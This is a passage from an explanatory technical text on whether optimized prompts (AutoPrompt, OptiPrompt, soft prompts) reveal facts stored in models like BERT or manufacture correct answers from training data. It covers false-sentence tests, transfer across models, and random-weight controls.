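$$\log P(a \mid q) + \log P(q),$$

where the second term rewards prompts that the model itself finds probable as text. They tested this on a small Llama model, with a separate search for each of 371 answers. A sampling method that used both terms produced prompts close to natural questions, and these made the answer only modestly less probable than the real question did. A search with the first term alone produced nonsense that often made the answer far more probable than the real question did.

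The search thus predictably produces unreadable prompts, so their strangeness is not evidence for or against hidden knowledge. The very high probabilities are more suspicious, because a prompt that was only a good wording of the question would be unlikely to make the answer so much more probable than the question itself does.

### Sentences that state a false fact

Shin and colleagues also put a sentence stating the fact before the prompt, so that BERT could copy the answer. They searched for new prompts to use with these sentences, and BERT gave the right answer for 90.73% of the facts. This might be because BERT is good at extracting answers from text, or because it had already stored many of them.

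To separate the two, they replaced the object in each sentence with a random one. For example, they changed the Japanese actor Ryo Kase's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire and counted "Yorkshire" as the correct answer. They then searched for prompts again using the altered facts.

| Method | True sentence (%) | False sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised extraction system from 2017 | 57.95 | 58.81 |
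| BERT, handwritten prompts | 69.06 | 28.02 |
| BERT, mined or paraphrased prompts | 76.55 | 30.79 |
| BERT, AutoPrompt | 90.73 | 56.43 |

The extraction system, trained to find relations in text, did equally well on both versions, so the false sentences are not harder to read. BERT must therefore have done worse on them largely because it had answered many of the original questions with the help of facts learned in training, and those facts now led it to the wrong answer.

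The 34-point drop doesn't measure how much BERT relied on memory. A false sentence contradicts BERT's memory but doesn't remove it, so BERT may have been able to get "Yokohama" from the text of the true sentence and still have been less likely to answer "Yorkshire" when given the false one. The score also counts only the false object as correct, so answers from memory and plain mistakes both count as failures. BERT answered "food" when a sentence called the Polish salad mizeria a sandwich, and RoBERTa answered "Kiss" when a sentence put the guitarist Alex Lifeson in Aerosmith instead of Rush.

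Shin and colleagues saw AutoPrompt's higher accuracy on the false sentences as further evidence that it makes better probes. But BERT's training text did not place Kase's birth in Yorkshire, so the rise from 28% to 56% cannot come from revealing facts. The search must have found tokens that make BERT rely more on the sentence and less on its memory. A prompt search can therefore raise accuracy by changing where the answer comes from. Ordinary LAMA prompts contain no sentence to copy, but the search can still exploit anything else that raises the score.

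### Trying the prompts on other models

If an unreadable prompt expresses the relation in a way that people fail to see, it should work on other models that know the same facts. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested this on 15 models, including BERT and RoBERTa, the left-to-right GPT-2 family, and BART and T5, which read a whole text before writing the answer. They measured the share of all test facts answered correctly, using only facts whose answer is a single token in every model's vocabulary. Always giving the most common answer scores 26.9% on this set.

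| Model tested | Handwritten (%) | AutoPrompt searched on BERT-base (%) | AutoPrompt searched on the same model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.8 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| BERT-large | 35.8 | 47.0 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.6 | 37.8 | 44.1 |
| T5-large | 28.2 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| BART-large | 27.1 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 7.2 | 4.7 | 11.4 |

Rakotonirina and colleagues stress how much accuracy falls when a prompt moves to a different model. Prompts searched on T5-large transferred especially badly to BERT-base, which scored 20.8% with them, less than the majority baseline. But the handwritten templates are a fairer standard for the question of hidden knowledge, and prompts searched on BERT-base beat them on 12 of the 14 other models, so part of the gain usually carries over.

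Whether a prompt's gain transfers to another model does not establish whether the gain was revealed or manufactured. A prompt that contains "mosques" supplies a hint that any model that has learned English can use, so a manufactured gain can transfer very well. A prompt can also reveal real knowledge and fail to transfer, since some string of tokens might happen to trigger BERT's memory of birthplaces because of a peculiarity in its training, and have no effect on T5.

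A loss of accuracy on another model doesn't show that a prompt supplies the answers, because prompts in ordinary English, such as "x recorded for y", lose accuracy too. On RoBERTa-large, AutoPrompt prompts from BERT-base scored 6.3 points lower than AutoPrompt prompts searched on RoBERTa-large itself. Mined and paraphrased prompts chosen on BERT-large lost 6.9 points. On T5-large, however, the unreadable AutoPrompt prompts lost about twice as much as the English ones, 9.7 points against 4.9, so they probably depend more on the particular model.

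However, the prompts do not depend on every detail of the model's weights. Rakotonirina and colleagues also used BERT-base models that differ only in their random seed. AutoPrompt prompts searched on the other copies scored 39.4% on the target copy, compared with 35.2% for the best mined or paraphrased prompts, even though those were selected on the target itself.

Unreadable prompts can even work on models of a very different size and from a different developer. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used the chatbot Vicuna to search for strings that have the same effect as an ordinary request. One string for "Describe the star formation process" ends in "cation of stars efect". Of 100 such strings, 71 got a fully adequate reply from Vicuna itself, 75 from Google's Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku, with GPT-4 as the judge. Many of the strings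 keep recognisable words from the request, and the search started from a readable guess by GPT-4. Both may help explain why the strings often work on other models.

A prompt's gain can transfer badly even when the prompt can hardly contain the answers. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions about tone, ritual or persona, rejected any that used the task's vocabulary, and kept those that scored best. On medical exam questions, such instructions brought Qwen3.5-27B to 88.1%. With a prompt from an optimizer that was free to describe the task, it reached 82.3%. An instruction without a single clinical term cannot teach medicine, but Batorski and colleagues found that the effects were highly specific to the model and the benchmark. Some of the gain may have nothing to do with medicine, since the same kind of search could also push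 models towards answer A.

Other recent tests show that an optimized prompt's effect depends on the model receiving it. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts optimized for one model helped another in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average loss of 1.4 points across 11 models on a test of drawing inferences from text, with about 90% of the individual predictions unchanged.

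### How models process them

Looking inside the network might settle questions that transfer results cannot. Kervadec and colleagues compared handwritten and AutoPrompt prompts in two OPT models. In the larger one, OPT-1.3b, AutoPrompt scored 46.1% and the handwritten prompts 28.8%, even though the AutoPrompt text was far less probable under the model. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, was about 30,000, compared with 400 for the handwritten prompts.

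They then recorded which units in the network's layers became active. Earlier research had linked these units to storing facts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in activated units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and only 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. Handwritten prompts that overlapped more also agreed more in their answers (a correlation of 0.60 in OPT-1.3b). The correlation was only 0.13 between handwritten and AutoPrompt prompts, so the model could evidently reach the same answer through largely different units.

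Kervadec and colleagues suggest that only natural language activates a "genuinely linguistic circuit". The units typical of AutoPrompt responded to fragments of computer code and special symbols, though in OPT-1.3b they also responded to many ordinary words. This part of the evidence is limited, because their criteria left only four such units in each model. If AutoPrompt does use a separate route through the model, it is unclear what that would mean for knowledge. The route could be one of several that lead to a stored fact, or it could bypass the fact and favour a likely answer. Training is necessary in either case, since the same search on untrained copies of OPT-1.3b found almost nothing that worked.

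Later experiments make the two routes look less separate. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. A simple classifier could tell searched prompts from natural ones using a few of the model's activations. But in most layers, setting those activations to zero changed the predictions about as much for natural prompts as for searched ones. In the models tuned to follow instructions, the representations of the two kinds of prompt became less similar in the middle layers and more similar again in the last few.

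Individual tokens also function somewhat like words in an ordinary prompt. In the 2023 transfer study, BERT-base's accuracy fell from 50.1% to 11.5% when Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the five tokens, and deleting the last token lowered accuracy more than deleting any other. Across six sets of prompts, the sets whose tokens were closer in meaning to the handwritten templates also scored higher, with a correlation above 0.9. This suggests that AutoPrompt's prompts partly express the relation, though six sets is a small sample and a related word can hint at the answer as well as express the relation.

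Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined such prompts token by token. They searched for ten-token strings that make a model write a particular continuation, mostly using the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They could shorten 73% of the strings without changing the output. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace, while others were keywords that only closely related tokens could replace, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token was nearly always necessary, and it usually formed a natural word sequence with the start of the continuation.

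Natural prompts behaved similarly. On average, Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens in a natural prompt and still get the same continuation. The model seems to rely on a few important words in both kinds of prompt, and it can combine those words with what it has learned. One unreadable string containing "Phoenix" led Pythia to write about the largest city in Arizona. When the researchers changed "Phoenix" to "Toronto", Pythia wrote about the largest city in Canada, a country the string does not mention.

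## Prompts made of learned vectors

AutoPrompt could choose only among the tokens in BERT's vocabulary, but BERT computes with the tokens' embeddings, so it can process any list of 768 numbers, including lists that match no token. A soft prompt consists of such vectors, which training adjusts to make the model give the right answers. In April 2021 two groups reported that soft prompts bring BERT to about 50% on LAMA, but they drew very different conclusions about what BERT knows.

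*Learning How to Ask* (Qin and Eisner, 2021) illustrates the advantage of vectors with the prompt "x performed until his death in y". The prompt suits the singer Cab Calloway but not the painter Mary Cassatt, who was a woman and too blind to paint in her last years. If the prompt consists of vectors, training can weaken "performed" and "his" without replacing them with other words. It can also emphasise a word by lengthening its vector.

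### Tuning the vectors

The other group, Zhong and colleagues, called their method OptiPrompt. Its basic form has the same layout as AutoPrompt, with the subject first, then five vectors, then the blank. The vectors start random. Each has 768 numbers, so the search adjusts 3,840 numbers per relation. Zhong and colleagues used the facts that Shin and colleagues collected for AutoPrompt, with 800 per relation for training and 200 for development.

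BERT's own weights stay frozen. Tuning changes only the prompt vectors, so as to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(o_j \mid t_r(s_j)),$$

where relation $r$ has $N$ training facts with subjects $s_j$ and objects $o_j$, and $t_r(s_j)$ is the prompt with subject $s_j$ filled in. Doubling the probability of a right answer lowers its term in the sum by 0.69, whether it goes from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. Every fact counts equally, so if 60% of the people in the training facts speak French, 480 of the 800 terms fall when the vectors make "French" more likely for everybody.

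In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the gradient was $(2, -1)$, and AutoPrompt had to jump to the embedding of an existing token. Gradient descent instead moves the vector slightly in the direction that raises the right answer's probability, say by $(0.02, -0.01)$. The log-probability rises by about $2 \times 0.02 + 1 \times 0.01 = 0.05$, which raises a probability of 5% to roughly 5.3%. The procedure then computes the gradient at the new position and takes another step. The gradient stays accurate because the steps are small, and the procedure has no candidate tokens to test. With 16 facts per step and ten passes through the 800 facts, OptiPrompt takes 500 steps per relation.

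A second version starts from the handwritten template. For "x is y citizen", it puts one vector before the blank and one after it, initialized with the embeddings of "is" and "citizen" respectively.

### What OptiPrompt gained

These are BERT-base's accuracies (%) on all of LAMA, on LAMA-UHN (without the facts that names give away) and on the two relations between countries and capitals:

| Prompt | LAMA | LAMA-UHN | Capitals |
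|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 21.8 | 68.0 |
| Handwritten or paraphrased, whichever is best | 34.1 | 28.7 | 65.0 |
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | 42.2 | 31.3 | 58.0 |
| OptiPrompt, five random vectors | 47.6 | 37.5 | 49.6 |
| OptiPrompt, ten random vectors | 48.1 | 37.9 | 60.7 |
| OptiPrompt, from the handwritten template | 48.6 | 38.4 | 59.6 |

Zhong and colleagues re-evaluated AutoPrompt's published prompts and got 42.2%, slightly below the 42.9% that Shin and colleagues had reported. They suspect that the two papers used different lists of candidate tokens. OptiPrompt's lead over AutoPrompt is at least as large on LAMA-UHN as on the full benchmark, so better guessing from the most obvious names does not explain the lead.

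The handwritten prompt still scores best on capitals. Zhong and colleagues speculate that few prompts retrieve capitals well and that gradient descent has trouble finding them. That may explain the low score with five random vectors, but the last version in the table started from the handwritten template. For the relation "capital of", tuning lowered that template's score from 73.8% to 56.7%, presumably because the new prompt suited the training facts better.

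Common answers do not easily explain the gain on some other relations. Accuracy on the region or district in which a place lies rose from 23.3% to 41.4%, while the same search on a network with random weights gets only 0.2% of these facts right. The vectors may have specified which kind of place LAMA counts as correct. A handwritten template often leaves that open. For example, BERT completes "Snowdon is located in ___" with Wales, which is true, but the answer in LAMA is the continent. With OptiPrompt, accuracy on continents rose from 25.4% to 86.3%, well above the 72% that BERT would get by always answering Antarctica. But OptiPrompt's answer for Snowdon is Antarctica. The vectors seem to have specified the type of answer and also made the most common one more likely.

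### Mixtures and changes at every layer

Qin and Eisner tuned many prompts per relation at once. They started from LPAQA's prompts, on average 28 mined ones per relation, and combined them in a mixture:

$$P(o \mid s, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_{r,i} \, P(o \mid t_{r,i}(s)), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_{r,i} = 1.$$

LPAQA had averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, which lets a single prompt nearly rule out an answer. In a mixture of plain probabilities it can't, so one prompt about performing can provide the answer for Calloway and another about painting the answer for Cassatt. Training adjusts the weights and the vectors together to minimise

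$$-\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_{r,i} \, P(o_j \mid t_{r,i}(s_j)).$$

Optimizing weights gave Jiang and colleagues about half of their gain, but it added little for Qin and Eisner. On BERT-large, the mined prompts scored 39.4% before tuning, 40.0% with tuned weights, 50.7% with tuned vectors and 51.0% with both. Qin and Eisner also let the weights depend on the subject, so that singers and painters could get different prompts, but training produced nearly the same weights for every subject and the scores barely changed.

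They also changed the prompt inside the network. BERT computes a new vector for each token at every layer. If $v_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of the $i$-th prompt token at layer $\ell$, Qin and Eisner replace it with

$$v_i^{(\ell)} + \Delta_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad \ell = 0, 1, \dots, L,$$

where layer 0 is the input and $L$ the number of layers. The corrections $\Delta$ start at zero, and stopping the training early keeps them small, so that the network's activity stays close to what ordinary text produces. With mined prompts, this raised BERT-base from 48.8% to 50.7% and BERT-large from 51.0% to 51.6%. On the smaller version of RoBERTa it did harm, and accuracy fell from 40.6% to 33.2%.

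### Starting from random vectors

Qin and Eisner then threw away the words of the mined prompts. They replaced each token's vector with a random one, drawn from a distribution that matches the model's embeddings as a whole, and kept only the number of tokens and the positions of the blanks. These prompts were almost useless before tuning. After tuning at every layer, they did about as well as the others:

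| Starting prompts | BERT-base before (%) | BERT-base after (%) | BERT-large before (%) | BERT-large after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 51.1 |
| Mined | 34.1 | 50.7 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Random vectors | 0.7 | 48.1 | 2.3 | 51.9 |

(The 28.9% comes from Qin and Eisner's own run; Petroni and colleagues had measured 32.3%. A more detailed table in the same paper gives 51.3% instead of 51.9% for the random start, which makes little difference.)

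Qin and Eisner conclude that this knowledge is "cheap to elicit" and that "language models know more than we realized". Their method doesn't require anyone to write or mine a good prompt, and tuning a single prompt on BERT-large takes a few minutes. But tuning needs several hundred known answers per relation, which a handwritten template doesn't.

A search that can start from random vectors may simply be fitting the known answers it is trained on, rather than drawing out knowledge the model already has. Random vectors contain nothing about musicians or instruments, so whatever makes the finished prompt suit that relation must have come from the training facts. Some of this is harmless, because any prompt has to specify the relation, as a handwritten template does in words. But the training facts also show which answers are frequent, and using either kind of information lowers the loss.

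The result from the random start can't settle the matter by itself, because we would also expect it if good prompts are plentiful and gradient descent can reach them from anywhere. But the number of adjustable values makes the rival reading more plausible. The mined prompts for a relation have about 145 tokens in total, and BERT-large has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector, so tuning every layer adjusts some 3.7 million numbers on at most 800 facts.

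Learned vectors can carry facts into a frozen model. In *Knowledge Prompts*, Dos Santos, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained a separate soft prompt for each of 1.1 million Wikidata entities. Adding the right entity's prompt to a simple question raised the accuracy of T5-base from 0.0% to 8.8% without any further training. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) stored whole documents in vectors at every layer of the language model Qwen3-8B. On multiple-choice questions about fictional patients, the model got 37.5% right without the patients' records, 87.4% with the full text, and 77.3% with vectors that took up a hundredth of the text's length.

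In both experiments, the training data contained the tested facts. A relation-level prompt is trained on different facts, so the only stored information that could help on the test would be general patterns, such as which names go with which answers.

### Trying to read the vectors

Qin and Eisner tried to see what a soft prompt for the relation between musicians and their instruments contained by looking up the word closest to each vector. They found words such as "saxophonist", "guitar" and "jazz". The words were mostly about music but didn't form meaningful phrases, and it was not obvious why they should make BERT name an instrument.

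The words nearest to a prompt's vectors may also mislead. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tuned soft prompts for GPT-2 on classification tasks such as telling positive from negative film reviews. They added a second term to the loss that kept the vectors close to a text they chose, such as the instructions for a different task or a random sentence. The nearest words then reproduced the chosen text almost exactly, while accuracy on the real task was usually within about 2% of the best soft prompt's. Nearest words about music are therefore weak evidence that a prompt asks about music, and a lack of suspicious words doesn't show that the prompt contains no hints.

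Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, instead checked which words BERT would predict at the position of each prompt vector. They used P-tuning, a closely related method in which a small extra network produces the prompt vectors. For the composer Claude Arrieu, who was born in Paris, the candidates next to the blank included London, Amsterdam and Paris. The candidates next to the composer's name included first names such as Albert and Victor, which combine with "Claude" to form other people's names. Wang and colleagues take these predictions as a sign that the prompt relies on shallow associations between words, though they call the link to biased answers a conjecture.

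### Facts about births and deaths

The gains were much smaller on Google-RE, the part of LAMA with three relations about births and deaths, where LPAQA had also gained little. BERT-large scored 9.7% with the handwritten templates and 12.9% with Qin and Eisner's best soft prompts. The right answer was among its top ten predictions 27.0% of the time with the templates and 34.7% with the soft prompts.

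With OptiPrompt, accuracy on birthplaces in T-REx went from 21.1% to 20.6%. If BERT held many birthplaces that the handwritten templates failed to retrieve, tuning should have retrieved more of them. As with AutoPrompt, the view that optimized prompts create knowledge also predicts a small gain here, because no answer is very common. But BERT may not have learned many of these facts, in which case no prompt could reveal them. The result mainly limits the claim that models know more than anyone realized, which has little support for this kind of fact.

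### Answers that never occur in training

Qin and Eisner report a more direct test in an appendix to their paper. They divided the T-REx facts again so that no test answer appears in the training or development facts. For example, if the answer to a test question is "guitar", no musician in the training facts for that relation plays the guitar. A prompt that repeats its training answers will therefore always be wrong.

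Starting from mined prompts, tuning raised BERT-base from 18.9% to 23.0% and BERT-large from 23.8% to 27.0%. These gains of 4.1 and 3.2 points are about a quarter of the 16.6 and 12.2 points gained from the same starting prompts on the ordinary split.

Qin and Eisner present this as evidence that their prompts generalise, and it does rule out the most extreme version of the rival reading, in which tuning only trains the prompt to produce common answers. But removing the shared answers also removed most of the gain, so the split favours the rival reading for most of the improvement.

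The quarter is a rough guide to how much the prompts revealed. It may be too low, because the tuned prompts probably still favour their training answers, which makes the right ones less likely. But a prompt tuned on Rome and Milan could make Florence more likely without revealing anything about a particular person, so the quarter may also be too high. Qin and Eisner tried only mined prompts on this split, so their results don't show whether random vectors would have kept any of their gain, although the "cheap to elicit" claim depends on the random start.

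Later researchers used a different check, a set of facts called WIKI-UNI in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. Favouring a common answer gains very little there. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, tested OptiPrompt on it. Wang and colleagues and Newman, Choubey and Rajani (2021), in *P-Adapters*, tested P-tuning. All three trained on the usual collection with its uneven answers. These are their results for BERT-base:

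| Method and comparison | LAMA (%) | WIKI-UNI (%) | Gain on LAMA | Gain on WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptiPrompt against handwritten, only answers of the right type allowed (Xu) | 37.1 → 49.7 | 20.0 → 23.1 | 12.6 | 3.1 |
| P-tuning against handwritten (Wang) | 29.6 → 49.4 | 14.8 → 22.3 | 19.8 | 7.5 |
| P-tuning against the average of many wordings (Newman) | 15.7 → 49.6 | 6.9 → 23.8 | 33.9 | 16.9 |

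Between a quarter and a half of the gain remains. Newman and colleagues report the largest gains because their comparison score is an average over about 40 wordings per relation, many of them poor. Xu and colleagues report the smallest, probably because their model could choose only among answers of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace, so a soft prompt couldn't gain by making BERT name a city instead of a country. This suggests that part of the remaining gain in the other two comparisons comes from specifying the question better. That helps BERT use what it has learned, but a clearer handwritten template might do the same.

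Wang and colleagues changed P-tuning's training to discourage the vectors from favouring any answer when the subject is masked. This clearly reduced the bias, yet accuracy on LAMA rose slightly, from 49.4% to 50.4%. If P-tuning's entire gain came from a fixed preference for common answers, reducing that preference should have lowered accuracy. However, the prompt could still make the model favour French whenever the subject is a person's name, so the experiment doesn't rule out every way the training answers could contribute to the gain.

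## Searching for prompts on a model with random weights

If a prompt search learns answers from its training facts, it should get some test facts right even on a network that has not been trained on any text. Zhong and colleagues tested this by searching for prompts on copies of BERT with random weights. They had first checked whether the training facts contain anything that would help with the test facts.

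### What the training facts give away

The simplest pattern is how often each answer occurs. Always giving the majority answer from the training facts scores 17.3% on LAMA. To see whether subject names help too, Zhong and colleagues trained a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that treats a name as an unordered collection of words. For relation $r$ and a subject whose name consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it picks the answer

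$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o} \; P(o \mid r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid o, r).$$

The first factor is how common the answer is for the relation. Each of the others is how often a token appears in the names of subjects with that answer, which the classifier estimates from the training facts as

$$P(w \mid o, r) = \frac{\text{count}(o, w) + 1}{\sum_{w' \in V} \left( \text{count}(o, w') + 1 \right)}.$$

The added 1 keeps a single unseen word from ruling an answer out.

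One example, with invented numbers, is the question of who makes the Chevrolet Impala. Of 800 training facts about manufacturers, 70 have the answer Honda and 20 have the answer Chevrolet. The word "Chevrolet" appears in 18 of the 20 Chevrolet names and in none of the Honda names, and "Impala" appears nowhere. The denominators can be ignored because the size of the vocabulary dominates them, which makes them almost the same for both answers. Chevrolet scores $20 \times 19 \times 1 = 380$ and Honda scores $70 \times 1 \times 1 = 70$, so the classifier answers Chevrolet, although it has no information about the Impala.

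This method scores 24.6% on LAMA, compared with 31.1% for BERT-base with handwritten templates. It scores 0.3% on the two relations between countries and capitals, but 62.0% on manufacturers, where always giving the majority answer scores 8.9%. It scores 59.6% on which organisation a subject is a member of, compared with 2.2% for the majority answer, and seems to have learned that anything with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, belongs to FIFA.

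BERT can also guess from names, but it learned those associations from its training text. The classifier learned its associations from a few hundred known facts per relation, the same facts that a prompt search uses. LAMA-UHN removes many of the questions about car makers because the product's name contains the answer, but its filters would not catch the link between "football" and FIFA.

A prompt could hold patterns of this kind much more easily than a list of facts. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that the number of question-and-answer pairs a model can memorise through a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

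### Two ways of removing the knowledge

Researchers studying what language models learn about grammar had already encountered this problem with probes. A probe is a classifier that typically predicts a property such as a word's part of speech from the model's internal numbers. Shin and colleagues avoided probes because a probe may learn the answers itself.

Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) proposed assigning each word a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appears, and training the probe to predict it. No model can have learned these labels from text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. On ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, a simple linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with an extra layer correctly predicted 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the larger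 probe could memorise so many random labels, its high score on the real ones is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, left the labels alone and removed information from the model's output instead. If $R$ is the model's internal numbers for a word, $T$ the property and $\mathbf{c}$ a function that discards part of $R$, the quantity of interest is the gain

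$$\mathcal{G}(T, R, \mathbf{c}) = I(T; R) - I(T; \mathbf{c}(R)),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Pimentel and colleagues disagree with the idea that a good probe should be too simple to learn the task. They recommend the best-performing probe, because a probe $q$ gives a lower bound,

$$I(T; R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

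and a better probe makes it tighter. Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before looking at $R$, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss.

This closely resembles the lower-bound argument for prompts, except that the probing estimate subtracts what a probe can achieve from label frequencies alone. A probe that has learned only how frequent each label is has a loss of $H(T)$, so its estimate of the information in the model is zero. LAMA accuracy has no such correction, so a prompt that has learned only the most frequent continent scores 72%.

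Zhong and colleagues adapted both ideas to facts:

- In the *random model* control, they give all of BERT's weights random values and then search for prompts as usual. A network like this can't know any fact, so every correct answer beyond pure chance must come from the search.
- In the *random embeddings* control, they randomise only the token embeddings and keep BERT's trained layers. (BERT uses the same embeddings to produce its answers, so that part changes as well.) Every token still has its own vector, so the network can tell "football" from "Chevrolet", but the vectors no longer carry the words' meanings.

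They also fine-tuned the two randomised networks, training all the weights on the same facts. This estimates how much a learner more flexible than a prompt could learn from those facts.

### What the searches found without any knowledge

These are the accuracies (%) on LAMA, averaged over the 41 relations:

| Method | All weights random | Only embeddings random | Trained BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
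| AutoPrompt, which picks vocabulary tokens | 0.0 | 4.0 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt, which tunes vectors | 16.6 | 20.3 | 48.6 |

Fine-tuning gets 21.0% with all weights random and 25.8% with random embeddings, so prompts miss some of the patterns in the training facts.

In a second comparison, Zhong and colleagues used a slightly smaller test set, limited to answers that are a single token in the vocabularies of several models. OptiPrompt scored 19.9% on the random version of BERT-base and 50.8% on the trained one. AutoPrompt scored 0.0% on the random version and 44.6% on the trained one.

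The lower-bound argument depends on the premise $C(t) \subseteq K$, which says that the model holds every fact it answers correctly with prompt $t$. This premise is false for a network with random weights. Such a network holds no facts, so $K$ is empty, yet with a prompt it answered 19.9% of the questions correctly.

Nearly all of these correct answers are majority answers, which account for 15.9 of OptiPrompt's 16.6 points on the full LAMA test set. The main exception is the relation for languages that people speak or write, where OptiPrompt got 25.3% right but majority answers account for only 7.3 points. The random network answered sometimes English and sometimes French, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it used people's names or mixed the two answers more or less at random.

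With random embeddings, OptiPrompt learned more than which answers are most common. It got 45.8% of the memberships right, while always giving the most common answer would get 2.2%, so it had probably found the link between "football" and FIFA. It also scored 42.8% on questions about which place a law or office applies to, such as the Governor of Tasmania, compared with 8.0% for the most common answer. BERT's trained layers may be able to copy a word from the subject into the blank even when the word's vector is random.

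Subtracting the random model's score from the trained model's could understate what the trained model knows, because trained BERT may also know some of the facts that the random network gets right. With handwritten templates, for instance, trained BERT already gets 72.2% of the native-language facts right, including many where the answer is French. For OptiPrompt, the subtraction gives $50.8 - 19.9 = 30.9$, almost exactly the 30.6% that trained BERT gets with handwritten templates on the same test set, but this match doesn't show that prompt optimization manufactured the entire gain.

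The control is more useful for comparing models. BERT-large scores 52.7% with OptiPrompt, about two points more than BERT-base. With random weights, however, BERT-large scores slightly less than BERT-base, 19.3% against 19.9%. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT-large stores one or two percent more of the facts, rather than just being better at exploiting the training facts because it is larger.

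### Prompts that give everyone the same answer

AutoPrompt scores 0% on the model with random weights, but the prompts it finds for trained BERT often contain information about the answers. For the relation between people and the positions they held, it found "x explorers voting municipal → consecrated y". With this prompt, BERT answers "bishop" for every person in the test set. Bishop is the right answer for 27.3% of them, and AutoPrompt's accuracy on the relation is 27.2%.

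For five more relations, AutoPrompt's prompt produces the majority answer more than 95% of the time. BERT predicts "jazz" for nearly every musician's genre, "midfielder" for nearly every footballer's position, "politician" for nearly everybody's occupation, and "IBM" for nearly every employer. For instruments it predicts "piano", even though the prompt ends in "electric", which might suggest a guitar. These relations include some of AutoPrompt's most impressive results. On the full test set, its accuracy on genre rose from 0.8% to 55.3%, exactly what OptiPrompt gets on a random network by always answering "jazz".

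The filter that bars known answers from the prompt doesn't prevent this, since "consecrated" is not the name of a position. This example shows why AutoPrompt can exploit the training facts on a trained network even though it can fail completely on a random one. Trained BERT has learned that "consecrated" goes with "bishop", so the search can raise that answer's probability by adding the word to the prompt. A random network has no such associations, and Zhong and colleagues presume that the search is too difficult there.

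Prompts in ordinary English can have the same effect. The handwritten template for positions is "x has the position of y", and LPAQA's search replaced it with "x has the position of a y". Adding "a" raises the share of people for whom BERT answers "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%, almost twice the true share. Accuracy doubles, from 8.0% to 16.1%, but accuracy stays at 5.1% among the people whose positions Zhong and colleagues could not predict from the training facts.

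Some of LPAQA's highest-ranked prompts for occupation, such as "y and actors x" and "y and player x", name common occupations. Even so, LPAQA's prompts produce the majority answer less often than AutoPrompt's or OptiPrompt's, possibly because prompts chosen from existing phrases fit the training facts less closely. Later researchers measured the bias toward the majority answer directly by removing the subject from the question.

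### Easy facts and hard facts

To see where the gains come from, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA's test facts into two groups. A fact is easy if at least one of three predictors trained on the training facts gets it right: the Naive Bayes classifier, the fine-tuned BERT with random embeddings, or the fine-tuned BERT with all weights random. The other facts are hard. BERT-base's accuracies (%), again averaged over relations, are:

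| Prompt | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Handwritten or paraphrased, whichever is best | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt improves on the handwritten templates by 26.7 points on the easy facts and by only 2.4 on the hard ones. There are more than twice as many hard facts, so it helps to convert the points into numbers of facts:

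$$\frac{0.267 \times 10{,}546}{0.267 \times 10{,}546 + 0.024 \times 23{,}493} \approx \frac{2{,}816}{2{,}816 + 564} \approx 0.83.$$

About five sixths of AutoPrompt's gain therefore comes from easy facts, which one can predict without any knowledge of the subject. OptiPrompt gains 34.1 points on the easy facts (about 3,600 facts) and 8.7 points on the hard ones (about 2,040), so roughly two thirds of its gain comes from easy facts.

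These shares are approximate because the calculation treats the accuracies as if every fact counted equally, when they are averages in which a relation with 200 facts counts as much as one with 1,000. When each relation's results are calculated separately and given equal weight, 86% of AutoPrompt's gain and 71% of OptiPrompt's come from the easy facts.

OptiPrompt's lead over AutoPrompt looks better, at 7.4 points on the easy facts and 6.3 on the hard ones. More than half of the additional correct answers are on hard facts, whichever way one weights the relations. Zhong and colleagues conclude that OptiPrompt is better than AutoPrompt both at learning from the training facts and at eliciting facts from BERT.

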